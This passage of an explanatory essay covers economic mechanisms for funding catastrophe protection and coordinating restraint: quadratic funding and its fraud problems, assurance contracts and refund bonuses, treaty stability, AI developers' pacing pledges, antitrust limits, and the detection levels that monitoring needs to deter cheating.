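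In 1990, George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite studied groups funding a public good in which only each member knows how much they value the good, anyone may refuse to take part, and the members' payments must cover the cost. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, the chance that the group provides the good falls towards zero as its membership grows, even if everyone knows that the good is worth more than it costs.

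Suppose 1,000 towns could share a warning system that costs 5,000. The system is worth either 20 or nothing to each town, with equal probability, so its total value is about 10,000. A town that reports no value can't be charged, because it would refuse to join. A town that values the system at 20 knows that its report is very unlikely to change whether the system is built, so it would pay only a tiny amount for that chance. It therefore has a strong reason to report no value too, and the towns raise almost no money.

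This result is less discouraging for dangers that a few large states or companies control, because each of them can affect the outcome. But small groups can collude more easily. Suppose the three countries value the centre at 35, 35 and 0, a total of only 70, so they shouldn't build it. If the first two both claim a value of 100, however, the centre is built under the rule, and neither is pivotal because the other's claim is enough on its own. They each gain 5 and pay no extra charge, while the third country loses 30.

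Buterin and colleagues describe VCG mechanisms as vulnerable to collusion and risky for participants. They cite laboratory experiments from 1980 in which variants of the mechanism succeeded, but also a later review that judged such mechanisms generally impractical.

### Quadratic funding

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, and the economists Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed a rule for a sponsor that has money to spend on public goods but doesn't know which ones deserve it. Anyone can propose a project, and people donate to the projects they value. The sponsor then tops up the donations *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, so that each project receives

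funding = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*cₙ*)²

If 100 people give 1 each, their project receives 100² = 10,000, of which the sponsor pays 9,900. If one person gives 100, the project receives 100 and the sponsor pays nothing. The largest subsidies therefore go to projects that help many people a little, which are the projects that ordinary donations underfund most.

Under the square-root formula, when donor *i* gives one more unit, the project's funding rises by (√*c*₁ + … + √*cₙ*) ÷ √*cᵢ*. If 100 people have each given 1, one more unit from any of them adds 100. A donor who ignores the cost to the sponsor keeps giving until the funding added by one more unit of their own money is worth just 1 to them. At that point, one more unit of project funding is worth √*cᵢ* ÷ (√*c*₁ + … + √*cₙ*) to donor *i*. These fractions add up to 1 across all the donors, so they stop giving when one more unit of funding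 is worth 1 to all of them together, which is what it costs. With ordinary donations, people stop as soon as one more unit is worth less than 1 to the keenest donor.

This proof assumes that somebody will pay an unlimited subsidy. If the donors pay it through their taxes and take this into account, they give less. In one case Buterin and colleagues work out, donations stop even though one more unit of funding would still produce 2 units of total benefit. They think this effect matters little for projects that help only a small part of the population, but protection from a catastrophe would help nearly everyone.

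A sponsor with a fixed budget can pay only a fraction α of the full subsidy. If α is 0.1, the 100 people who give 1 each raise 1,090 instead of 10,000. Donations then stop when one more unit is worth about 10. This is far from the ideal, but much better than ordinary donations if thousands of people benefit.

The proof also assumes that each extra unit of money does less good than the last. That isn't true of a monitoring centre that costs 90 and is useless if only 60 is raised. Donors may hold back from such a project unless they expect others to give. For these cases, Buterin and colleagues suggest adding an assurance contract, a pledge that binds only if enough others make it.

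### Fake identities and colluding donors

One person who poses as 100 people and gives 1 under each name also gets 10,000 for a project, and that project may simply be their own bank account. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. Buterin and colleagues calculate that, when α is 0.1, someone who gives *x* under each of 20 names pays 20*x* and receives 40*x*. They conclude that the fraud is profitable only with more than 1/α names, here 10. But the 40*x* leaves out the part of the formula that returns the donations. Including it raises the payout to 58*x* and makes the fraud profitable with only two names. Buterin and colleagues say that the system "simply cannot get off the ground" without some control of fraud.

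Real people can also work together to get a larger subsidy, and identity checks do not stop them. Suppose two project owners have 100 each to donate. If each gives it all to their own project, each project receives 100. If they each split their money evenly between the two projects, each project receives (√50 + √50)² = 200. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) analyses this kind of swap on Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software. If one owner keeps the bargain and the other cheats, the honest owner's project receives only 50, but owners can take part in repeated rounds, which gives them a reason to keep their word. The incentive to collude weakens when the sponsor's money is limited.

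The same trick works with votes. Optimism, an Ethereum-based network, rewards past work through a vote among members who cannot create extra accounts. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) shows that under a square-root rule, two of these members could still each gain about 41 per cent more influence by splitting their votes between both members' favourite projects. The problem is much larger without identity checks. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) estimates that an attacker with many accounts could match the honest voters in five cryptocurrency organisations for less than a thousandth of the cost under ordinary voting by wealth.

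Larger conspiracies may collapse by themselves. In an example from Buterin and colleagues, 100 people donate $1,000 each and share a payout of $1 million, for a profit of $9,000 each. A member who secretly donates nothing saves $1,000 and loses only $199 of their share. If everyone reasons this way, the scheme collapses. But a ringleader who can see who has donated can refuse to share the money with anyone who hasn't, and donations on a public blockchain are visible to everyone.

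### What happened on Gitcoin and Giveth

Gitcoin has run quadratic funding rounds since 2019. The best-known figures on fraud are from its fourteenth round, in June 2022. According to the history *Gitcoin Grants Rounds*, analysts judged 16,000 of the 44,000 contributors to be fake and saved $879,000 by detecting them. However, the AI model Claude wrote the history from posts on Gitcoin's forum, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

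The table shows three later sets of rounds for open-source software and one round for computer security. Giveth, another donation platform, ran the last two. The open-source figures come from *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective*, and the security figures come from EtherWorld's *Ethereum Security QF Round Closes With Record 637 ETH Matching Pool* (2026). ETH is Ethereum's currency, and the security round's pool was worth more than $1 million.

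| Round | Sponsors' money | Donations | Donors | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GG22, late 2024 | $1,518,000 | $294,972 | 28,190 | 496 |
| GG23, April 2025 | $600,000 | $95,278 | 9,991 | 235 |
| GG24 software rounds, October 2025 | $300,000 | $36,657 | 1,286 | 64 |
| Ethereum security, April–May 2026 | 637.4 ETH | over $315,000 | 3,934 | 134 |

The number of donors fell sharply between 2024 and 2025, but the later rounds also covered far fewer projects and offered less money. The retrospective also mentions tired donors and a general slowdown in this kind of funding. Donations were small compared with the subsidy. In October 2025, sponsors supplied about eight dollars for every dollar donors gave, so the donors' main contribution was information about which projects they valued.

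The organisers tried several remedies for fraud. In the two GG24 software rounds, donors had to pass an identity check, which scored the evidence that each was a real and separate person, and donations under a dollar did not count. The organisers also used a formula, Connection-Oriented Cluster Match, that reduces the subsidy when a project's donors appear closely connected. They then looked for fake donors by hand. *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* reports that removing those they found had no practical effect once they had applied the formula. This is encouraging, but it is the organisers' own assessment and does not cover any fakes they missed. For the security round, Giveth's *Matching Eligibility for Donations* also ruled out donations made with money that had already passed through a project.

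These checks can exclude honest supporters too. In a round in early 2025, a small project called PinSave complained that it had received less than it expected even though its donors had verified their identities. The organisers replied in *ENS x Octant Public Goods Round Results & Wrap-up* (2025) that PinSave had raised about $10 from three people. Two had given to no other project, and the third had probably failed the identity check. A few loyal supporters can look much like a few fake accounts. Buterin and colleagues had foreseen a version of this problem. They wanted quadratic funding to help communities organise themselves, but it works as intended only if the donors don't already have strong ties.

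Gitcoin no longer relies on quadratic funding alone. It says GG24 distributed over $1.8 million in total through quadratic funding and five other methods, including payment for work that had already proved useful.

### Who would pay for safety

Nielsen suggests that cryptocurrency could make VCG mechanisms and other new kinds of market practical, and cites the paper by Buterin and colleagues. He says it is not obvious that the idea would help with the dangers he has in mind, but that it is worth exploring.

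The 2026 security round is the closest test so far because it used quadratic funding to pay for shared protection. The projects included an emergency service for victims of hacks and a tool that lets people cancel risky permissions on their accounts. Much of this is safety that the market does not provide. An essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review explains that companies spend too little on computer security partly because criminals break into one firm's computers to hide an attack on another, and the first firm has little reason to pay to protect the second.

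Quadratic funding helped to divide the subsidy but didn't raise the money for it. About 78 per cent of the pool came from one sponsor, TheDAO Security Fund, whose wealth is money that nobody claimed after the recovery from a 2016 hack of The DAO, an investment fund run by software on Ethereum. Gitcoin's *TheDAO Security Fund* (2026) puts the unclaimed money at more than 75,000 ETH, most of which the new fund is investing to earn an estimated $8 million a year. According to Bankless, a cryptocurrency news outlet, nearly all the unclaimed money came from people who had overpaid for their original stakes. The trading firm Wintermute added $200,000 to the pool after donations had closed, too late to encourage more giving.

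For few dangers is there a forgotten fortune to pay for protection. A national government could fund the subsidy from taxes, but for a danger to the whole world, countries would first have to agree on who pays into the pool. Each would prefer that the others pay, which is the same problem the three countries had with their monitoring centre.

### Valuing a danger that nobody can see

Even a perfect mechanism can only make people honestly report what they believe protection is worth, and their beliefs may be wrong. If the three countries underestimate the danger and value the monitoring centre at half its true worth, they will honestly report 30, 17.5 and 10. The total is 57.5, so they won't build a centre that is really worth 115.

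People may find protection particularly hard to value because, when it works, there is no loss to price. The essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review argues that losses are often easier to price than gains. When someone pollutes a person's water, the loss is the cost of cleaning or replacing it, but it is unclear how much that person should pay to make drinkable water cleaner.

The security round offers slight evidence of this. The emergency service, SEAL 911, received the most money, about 31.2 ETH. Blockscout, which lets anyone inspect blockchain activity, was the only general infrastructure project in the top ten. EtherWorld suggests that infrastructure may feel less urgent than responding to attacks. One round cannot establish this, and donors may have thought the emergency service was more useful. EtherWorld was also a media partner of Giveth, so its generally glowing account of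 the round should be read with some caution.

The organisers counted donations from certified security professionals four times as heavily when calculating the subsidy, to bring in better judgement. Of the 200 people with the certificate, 172 donated. The extra weight is sensible if experts understand the dangers better, but it means the proof that the formula finds the right amount of funding no longer applies, and it gives power to whoever chooses the experts. According to Giveth's *A Month Focused on Ethereum Security*, the security firm CertiK gave these experts $50,000 to donate. Donations from that money show which projects the experts prefer, but not how much they would give up for safety themselves.

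The amounts raised don't show whether anyone became safer, and that would be hard to find out. According to *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, measuring what a public good achieved is an unsolved problem when its effects take years to appear and nobody knows what would have happened without it.

### Paying for protection and stopping harm

Protection such as vaccine research or a monitoring centre can still help if some people refuse to pay for it, but preventing a harmful act requires the person who wants to commit it to refrain.

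Buterin and colleagues considered letting people make negative contributions, which reduce a project's funding just as donations increase it. If 100 people give 1 each to support a project and 40 spend 1 each to oppose it, the project receives (100 − 40)² = 3,600 instead of 10,000. This accounts for the harm to the opponents, but it can only withhold the sponsor's money, so a company with its own investors could carry on as before.

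The pivotal mechanism could in theory determine whether a dangerous project should go ahead. Suppose a developer would gain 50 by releasing a system that would cost each of three neighbours 30. The total is −40, so the rule forbids the release. If the system would cost each neighbour only 10, the total is 20, and the developer may release it after paying a charge of 30. The neighbours can't receive that money as compensation, because they would then have a reason to exaggerate the harm. The mechanism also requires someone with the power to stop the developer if the total is negative.

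Without that power, the neighbours could pay the developer to hold back. But paying people not to do harm gives others a reason to threaten it. The payments also have to reach everyone who could do the damage. If 100 laboratories could each publish the instructions for a deadly virus, paying 99 of them to keep quiet fails if the last one publishes.

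## Commitments that take effect only if others join

Companies or countries that would all gain by holding back together may still refuse, because none wants to hold back alone. In the version of the five-plant example where an accident anywhere costs every firm 1,000, a firm gains 5 if all five take the precaution but loses 7 if it is the only one to do so. A conditional commitment binds a firm only if enough others make the same promise, so it removes the risk of losing 7.

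### Assurance contracts

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, separates the fear of acting alone from the wish to free-ride. His example is a town on a flooding plain that needs a dike six feet high, and a lower one would be useless. A resident who helps to build it ends up with 900 if the others help too, but loses 100 in wasted effort if they don't. One who stays at home gets 950 if the others build the dike and nothing if they don't. Staying at home is better in both cases, because it avoids wasted work if the neighbours don't help and provides the dike without any work if they do. Even people who would never knowingly free-ride might stay at home because they expected their neighbours to do the same.

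Suppose the town's mayor offers an assurance contract, under which work on the dike will start only if enough residents come to the town hall to finish it in time. Nobody can now lose the 100, but a resident still gets 950 by staying at home and only 900 by helping. The mayor can remove that incentive too by starting work only if everyone in town signs, because a resident who refuses then gets no dike.

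However, people still have to expect one another to sign. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only their own choice. Everyone signing is an equilibrium, but so is nobody signing, because one signature achieves nothing. With 25 residents there are more than 33 million equilibria, and the town gets its dike in only one of them. If signing takes even a little effort, such as walking to the town hall, anyone who expects the contract to fail has a reason not to sign, and not signing makes it fail.

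The crowdfunding site Kickstarter works this way, collecting donors' money only if a project reaches its target. By October 2018, about 36 per cent of its 420,650 projects had succeeded. Of those that failed, 84 per cent had raised a fifth of their target or less. Many of these were probably not worth funding, but the same pattern would appear if donors gave up on projects that started slowly.

### Paying people who sign a contract that fails

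Tabarrok's remedy is the dominant assurance contract, which also pays its signers a bonus if too few sign. Suppose a safeguard is worth 5 to each of ten laboratories, and a sponsor offers to build it if enough of them sign. Each signer pays 3 if enough sign and receives 1 from the sponsor if too few do. The table shows what one laboratory gets depending on how many of the other nine sign.

| Others who sign | All ten needed: sign | All ten needed: stay out | Eight needed: sign | Eight needed: stay out |
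|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 9 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

If all ten must sign, signing is a dominant strategy, so all ten sign and the sponsor never has to pay the bonuses. Tabarrok compares this to deposit insurance, which can prevent a bank run because savers know they would get their money back.

The drawback is that any laboratory can veto the safeguard. A laboratory that would gain only 2 from it would lose 1 by signing, so it would stay out. The sponsor would then pay the other nine laboratories a total of 9 in bonuses, and the safeguard would not be built.

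The sponsor could guard against this by requiring only eight signatures, but that would bring back free-riding. Once eight others have signed, a laboratory gets 5 by staying out and only 2 by signing. Tabarrok shows that if each laboratory makes a definite choice rather than a random one, exactly eight sign and the group still gets its safeguard. The other two contribute nothing, so every laboratory would like to be one of them, and there are 45 possible pairs. If the laboratories can't agree on which two stay out, and each decides at random with the same odds, in equilibrium each signs about 76 per cent of the time and the contract succeeds in about 56 per cent of cases. Without the bonus, it would succeed in at most about 34 per cent.

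So far the sponsor has known what the safeguard is worth to each laboratory, but Tabarrok also considers a sponsor who knows only how these values are distributed across the group. If the values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, and the group is large, a profit-seeking sponsor maximizes profit by requiring about half of the members to sign. The contract then succeeds only about half the time, even if the safeguard costs nothing to produce. It succeeds much more often when the members' values are close together.

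*Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that such contracts can't raise much money under most realistic conditions, because it is hard to find many people who value a good above some minimum. I expect this difficulty to matter less for ten laboratories, whose risks a sponsor could investigate, than for the population of a city.

### Experiments with refund bonuses

Tabarrok has since tested refund bonuses with fellow economists Cason and Zubrickas. In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (2021), they gave groups of ten Purdue University students two minutes at a time to fund imaginary projects. Each project cost 300 experimental dollars and was worth a random amount between 20 and 100 to each student, who knew only their own figure. The students saw every contribution as it arrived. They could add to their own at any time but could not withdraw it, and always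 had two projects to choose between.

If a project raised 300, all ten students received its value, including any who had given nothing. If it fell short, contributors got their money back. Under some rules they also got a bonus of 20 per cent of what they had offered, either for contributions made at any time or only for those made in the first minute.

| | No bonus | Bonus at any time | Bonus in first minute |
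|---|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 74 of 170 (43.5%) | 133 of 220 (60.5%) | 154 of 230 (67.0%) |
| Average shortfall of failed projects | 86.2 | 29.0 | 49.8 |
| Average bonus paid per project | none | 21.43 | 12.79 |
| Fundraiser's average return if a project costs 273 | 15.41 | 3.09 | 16.39 |

Both bonuses raised the success rate by more than chance would easily explain, but the difference between them was not statistically significant. The early bonus has the practical advantage of speed. Students who could earn a bonus at any time tended to wait for one another and then rush to contribute at the end, and some groups ran out of time. In the typical case, it took 110 of the 120 seconds for the gap to become small enough that one student could gain by closing it alone, compared with 58 seconds with the early bonus.

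Cason and colleagues also tested whether the bonuses could pay for themselves. If a project actually costs 273 and the fundraiser keeps any money raised above that, the early bonus does roughly as well as no bonus, since the gap between 16.39 and 15.41 is well within the margin of error. The bonus for contributions at any time costs more than it brings in. With a smaller early bonus of 10 per cent, only 49 per cent of projects were funded.

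Every project in the experiment was worth more than it cost, so the experiment couldn't show whether bonuses also draw money into bad projects. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024), in *Signaling Quality*, argue that bonuses may do the opposite. A fundraiser with a strong project is less likely to have to pay the bonus and so is more willing to offer one, which means investors can treat the offer as a sign of quality. The paper reports experimental support for this.

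Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes an experiment, by the same three economists, that is closer to the case where eight laboratories out of ten suffice. A buyer needed several owners to sell their assets, and an owner who held out could earn more than those who sold. Owners who agreed to sell got a bonus if too few others did. By the second half of the sessions, the bonus had raised total sales by 35 per cent, and groups met the threshold nearly twice as often as without it. The result suggests that bonuses can help even when the threshold leaves room for free-riding.

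Tabarrok says of the bonuses that "they work!" in *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), published on Marginal Revolution, a blog he co-writes. He invented the mechanism and took part in all three studies, so independent tests would be more convincing.

Other economists have tested plain refunds, with mixed results. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, asked 3,000 households to donate to a university and found that promising a refund increased giving, as did announcing that part of the money had already been raised. Jacobson and Spraggon (2025), in *No Refund, No Problem*, found only a weak effect in the laboratory, where almost every group reached its threshold anyway. In their game, a contribution did some good even if the group missed the threshold, so people had less reason to fear contributing alone.

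### Why large treaties tend to be shallow

In all the laboratory studies, an experimenter held the money and enforced the rules, but nobody can do this for sovereign states. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded that when many countries share a resource, they can achieve little through treaties that no third party can enforce. *International environmental agreements reconsidered* gives the general result that a few countries can often gain a good deal by cooperating, as in the four-member North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty, while a great many can keep an agreement going only if it gains them little.

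Suppose ten identical countries pollute the same air. When any country cuts a unit of pollution, every country gains 1. Cutting *a* units costs the country making the cut *a*² ÷ 2, so each further unit costs more than the last. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit. If *m* countries sign a treaty and choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, each cuts *m* units. A member's gain from the treaty is *m*² in cleaner air minus *m*² ÷ 2 in costs. If a country leaves, the others scale back to *m* − 1 units each, and the leaver still benefits from those cuts while cutting only 1 unit itself.

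| Members | Cut by each | Gain from staying | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

(Cuts by countries that never joined add the same amount to both of the last columns, so the table leaves them out.)

A treaty of four or more countries falls apart because each member would gain by leaving. Nordhaus (2015) calls this the small coalition paradox in *Climate Clubs*. In his similar model, only coalitions of two or three countries are stable, no matter how many countries there are or how bad the pollution is. If the ten countries form five pairs, they cut 20 units in total, which is twice what they would cut separately but only a fifth of the 100 they would cut together.

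An assurance contract between countries would not solve this. If the treaty lapsed as soon as one of the ten left, a leaver would get 9.5, which is what each country gets when all of them act separately, instead of the 81.5 it would get if the other nine kept the treaty. No country would leave if it believed that threat. But the other nine would have no reason to carry it out, because they would each get 41.5 by keeping a treaty among themselves and only 9.5 by abandoning it. A country thinking of leaving can work this out, so it leaves. The threshold works for ten laboratories because they have signed a contract that a court will enforce, whereas countries can always renegotiate.

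### Penalties for countries that stay out

Nordhaus reports that Barrett's later research found very few treaties on global public goods that got countries to invest much more than they would have anyway. Those that did had external penalties, which are punishments in another area of the countries' relations. For example, a country that refuses to protect whales might face a tariff on related goods. This doesn't defeat the treaty's purpose, because the punishing countries don't have to start killing whales themselves.

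Nordhaus proposed a climate club on this principle. Members would agree on a minimum carbon dioxide price, perhaps $25 a tonne, and each would meet it through a tax or a market in permits. They would also charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In the ten-country example, suppose each member's tariff costs an outsider 4. A country that left the full treaty would face nine tariffs, which would lower its payoff by 36, from 81.5 to 45.5. That is less than the 50 it gets by staying.

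Nordhaus calculated that a fairly low tariff would persuade most countries to join the club as long as the carbon price was no more than about $50 a tonne. This assumes that outsiders don't retaliate with tariffs of their own, which is a strong assumption for large trading nations. He describes the club as an idealised blueprint that will never exist in its pure form.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the gases that damage the ozone layer, combined an entry threshold with trade measures. It could take effect only after at least 11 parties accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption in 1986 had ratified it. A government could therefore sign without worrying that its industry would give up the gases while most competitors kept using them. Once the treaty was in force, its members had to ban imports of the gases from countries outside it, and later restrictions covered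 exports and some products that contained the gases, which made free-riding expensive. From 1990 a fund also helped poorer countries pay to switch, which gave countries with less to gain a reason to join. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the treaty.

The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had only the first of these features. It could take effect only after 55 countries ratified it, including rich countries responsible for 55 per cent of the rich world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. It did so in 2005 without the United States. Countries outside it faced no trade penalty, and neither did Canada when it announced its withdrawal in 2011.

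The comparison makes the Montreal Protocol look slightly better than it should, because ozone was an easier problem. Substitutes for the gases were being developed, and American officials expected the benefits of a phase-out to exceed the costs by so much that it would have been worthwhile for the United States alone. Trade measures therefore needed to provide less of an incentive than they would in a treaty that required countries to give up something they valued highly.

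### What AI developers have promised

An AI developer that pauses while its rivals carry on may lose customers and influence without making anyone much safer. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

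This makes Anthropic's conduct depend on how far behind its competitors are. It isn't an assurance contract, because competitors couldn't meet the condition by signing an agreement. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant. If every developer adopted the same rule, at most one could be far enough ahead to pause, and in a close race none would be. An assurance contract would be most valuable in a close race, because each company could agree to stop if the others did.

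In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that development should be paced and pledged to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who controls the developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but this did not commit his company to any of the steps. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models, as ETV Bharat (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

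None of these statements had both a trigger and a penalty. Altman's pledge comes closest to a conditional commitment, since it answered a rival's promise. An early promise may encourage later ones. Without bonuses, the students in Cason and colleagues' experiment were less likely to contribute late in the round if the others had given little at the start. But matching a rival's evaluators would demand far less of OpenAI than matching a pause, and OpenAI would forfeit nothing by withdrawing its pledge. The company heads offered only opinions on the pace of development.

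A conditional commitment might bar signatories from training any model above a certain size for a year, starting once developers with 90 per cent of the industry's largest computing clusters have signed. Each signatory would deposit a large sum and lose it if it broke the limit. The threshold would ensure that no company had to stop alone, and the deposit would discourage cheating if people outside the company could detect it. A company that never signed would have no deposit to lose, so the pact would also need something like the Montreal Protocol's trade measures, such as a promise by chip makers not to supply non-signatories.

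A refund bonus probably wouldn't add much. It would have to be large to matter to companies this size, and a company that expected the pact to fail could sign just to collect it. The sponsor would also have to be right that the companies gain from slowing down together. A company that expected to win the race might not gain from that, and it would then be in the same position as the laboratory that gains only 2.

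### Antitrust law

Antitrust law might deter even companies that wanted to sign such a pact. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts generally treat an agreement between competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal in itself, without weighing its possible benefits. A pact to delay new models looks rather like an agreement to limit output. Written thresholds and deposits would make the promise credible, but they would also make the agreement easy to prove. Private parties who win an antitrust case can claim three times their losses.

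Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

Antitrust law restricts companies less when they act alone. Anthropic could admit evaluators or delay a model without any agreement, and OpenAI could independently decide to do the same. The legal risk grows when one company publicly offers to slow down if its rivals will, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat an invitation to collude as unlawful even if nobody accepts it. Coordination on pace is therefore the legally riskiest of Amodei's three steps. Courts are more lenient when competitors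 write technical standards together, and weigh the benefits against any harm to competition. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, though a favourable answer doesn't stop private lawsuits.

Companies may also lobby jointly for a law that slows all of them down. Such lobbying is generally lawful even if they hope to gain from it, and the law would bind firms that refused to sign a commitment. This approach requires a government willing to pass the law.

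European law is somewhat more flexible. It allows an agreement between competitors if it brings benefits that consumers share, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. In a decision published in 2000, the European Commission let the makers of nearly all the washing machines sold in Europe agree to stop selling the least efficient models. The Commission could compare the higher price of a better machine with the savings on the buyer's electricity bill, and add an estimate of the benefit from less pollution. AI companies that agreed to slow down would have to justify higher prices or later products by a lower chance of disaster, and they have no agreed figure for that chance. The regulator would also want to know whether the leading companies just wanted to keep newcomers from catching up.

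## How much monitoring an agreement needs

An agreement between AI developers, backed by deposits they would lose if caught cheating, works only if outsiders have a high enough chance of detecting cheating. The chance required depends on how much a developer could gain by cheating and how much it would lose if caught.

### The chance of detection that deters cheating

Suppose a company has joined a pact. Breaking it brings the company a gain of G if nobody finds out and costs it P if somebody does. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth (1 − *p*)G − *p*P on average. Keeping the pact is worth 0 by comparison, so the company has no reason to cheat as long as

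*p* ≥ G ÷ (G + P)

With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 40, a 20 per cent chance of detection is enough. If the gain is 1,000 and the penalty is still 40, the chance has to be at least 96 per cent. Raising the penalty to 4,000 would bring it back down to 20 per cent, but a company can't lose more than it owns, so this remedy has the same limit as liability.

The condition is hardest to meet for a technology where a single success could be decisive. The gain is enormous, and the winner may become too powerful for anyone to punish, so detection helps only if it comes before the success. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that limiting a country to a hundred nuclear weapons requires less monitoring than limiting it to none, because a few hidden weapons matter much more when nobody is supposed to have any.

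The formula also assumes that detected cheating is always punished. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. Suppose only half of detected violations lead to punishment and the cheat otherwise keeps its gain. The required chance of detection then rises from 20 to 40 per cent when the gain is 10, and even perfect monitoring is not enough when the gain is 1,000.

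### Warning time

Warning time is the time between the discovery of a violation and the moment when it is too late to respond. Slow projects allow more warning time and give monitors more chances to detect them. If inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of spotting a secret project each month, they have a 96 per cent chance of spotting it within 15 months. If the other parties then need six months to respond, the project has to take at least 21 months for this monitoring to deter a cheat who would gain 1,000. This assumes that each month is a fresh chance, but inspectors who don't know that a site exists may miss it every month.

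Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships partly because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open. Software can be copied in minutes, so monitors of a software agreement have to catch violations at an earlier, slower stage.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that see each other's progress only after a delay. Each firm chooses how fast to develop a technology while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of the safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Because of the delay, a firm can break an understanding not to outpace the research and build a lead before its rival responds.

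If the risk is low, no such understanding can last, however short the detection delay. If the risk is high enough, the understanding can survive any delay. At intermediate risk, it can last only if the delay is short. With a constant hazard, and the other numbers taken from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, lowering the hazard by a third cuts the longest workable delay to about a seventh. A lower hazard requires faster detection because the firms have less to fear from the disaster itself. Fast detection makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because both firms racing is also an equilibrium at every delay.

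### Monitors who answer to the people they watch

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had successfully shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems for generations, as well as some that had failed. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified features that the lasting institutions had in common, two of which concern enforcement. The monitors were either users of the resource themselves or accountable to the users, and people who broke the rules faced graduated sanctions, which started small and grew with the seriousness and number of their offences.

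Monitoring often took little extra effort because it was part of ordinary life. Where farmers took turns drawing water from a canal, the next in line had a strong reason to notice if the farmer before him took too long. Other communities paid people to catch rule-breakers. In the Swiss village of Törbel, the official who fined people for grazing too many cows could keep half of each fine.

Small fines can be consistent with the deterrence formula. A low penalty requires a high chance of detection, and neighbours were likely to notice someone taking an extra hour of water. The gain from that hour was also small. Ostrom thought many people were willing to follow the rules as long as most others did, so monitoring reassured the honest as well as deterring cheats. A light first penalty was enough to remind someone who had made a mistake or had a bad year, without turning them against the arrangement.

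The cases Elinor Ostrom studied involved between about 50 and 15,000 people and resources that could recover from a few violations. Making monitors answerable to those they watch could also help countries or companies trust an inspector. Graduated sanctions, which start small and increase with repeated violations, are less suitable when the first violation could be catastrophic.

### Why countries refuse inspections

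Monitoring can also harm the party being monitored. Nielsen notes that surveillance has helped control fire, disease and nuclear weapons, but that it gives the watchers power over the people they watch. Coe and Vaynman argue that the same problem largely explains why countries rarely agree to limit their arms, even though an agreement could save both sides the cost of an arms race.

In their model, an agreement has to meet two requirements. The first is transparency, which means the monitoring country must be likely enough to detect cheating. The second is security, which means inspections must not reveal so much about the other country's defences that the monitoring country would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement.

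Suppose a country would gain 10 by cheating undetected and lose 40 if caught. The chance of detection must then be at least 20 per cent to deter it. The inspections also reveal military secrets. Every 10 percentage points of detection give the monitoring country information worth 5 in an attack. If the agreement is worth 15 to that country, it will keep the agreement only if the chance of detection is no more than 30 per cent, so any level between 20 and 30 per cent works. If the gain from cheating were 1,000, the chance of detection would have to be 96 per cent. Inspections would then give the monitoring country information worth 48, so no level of inspection could both deter cheating and keep the monitoring country in the agreement.

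Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a country was cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting cheating was. With perfect monitoring, a country that started to arm would be no better off than if there had been no agreement, because its rival would know at once and could respond just as it would have anyway. Both sides would save money for as long as the agreement lasted.

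They test the argument on three periods:

- **Iraq, 1990–2003.** Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but inspecting them would have shown how to get past his guards. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. His fears were reasonable, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons.
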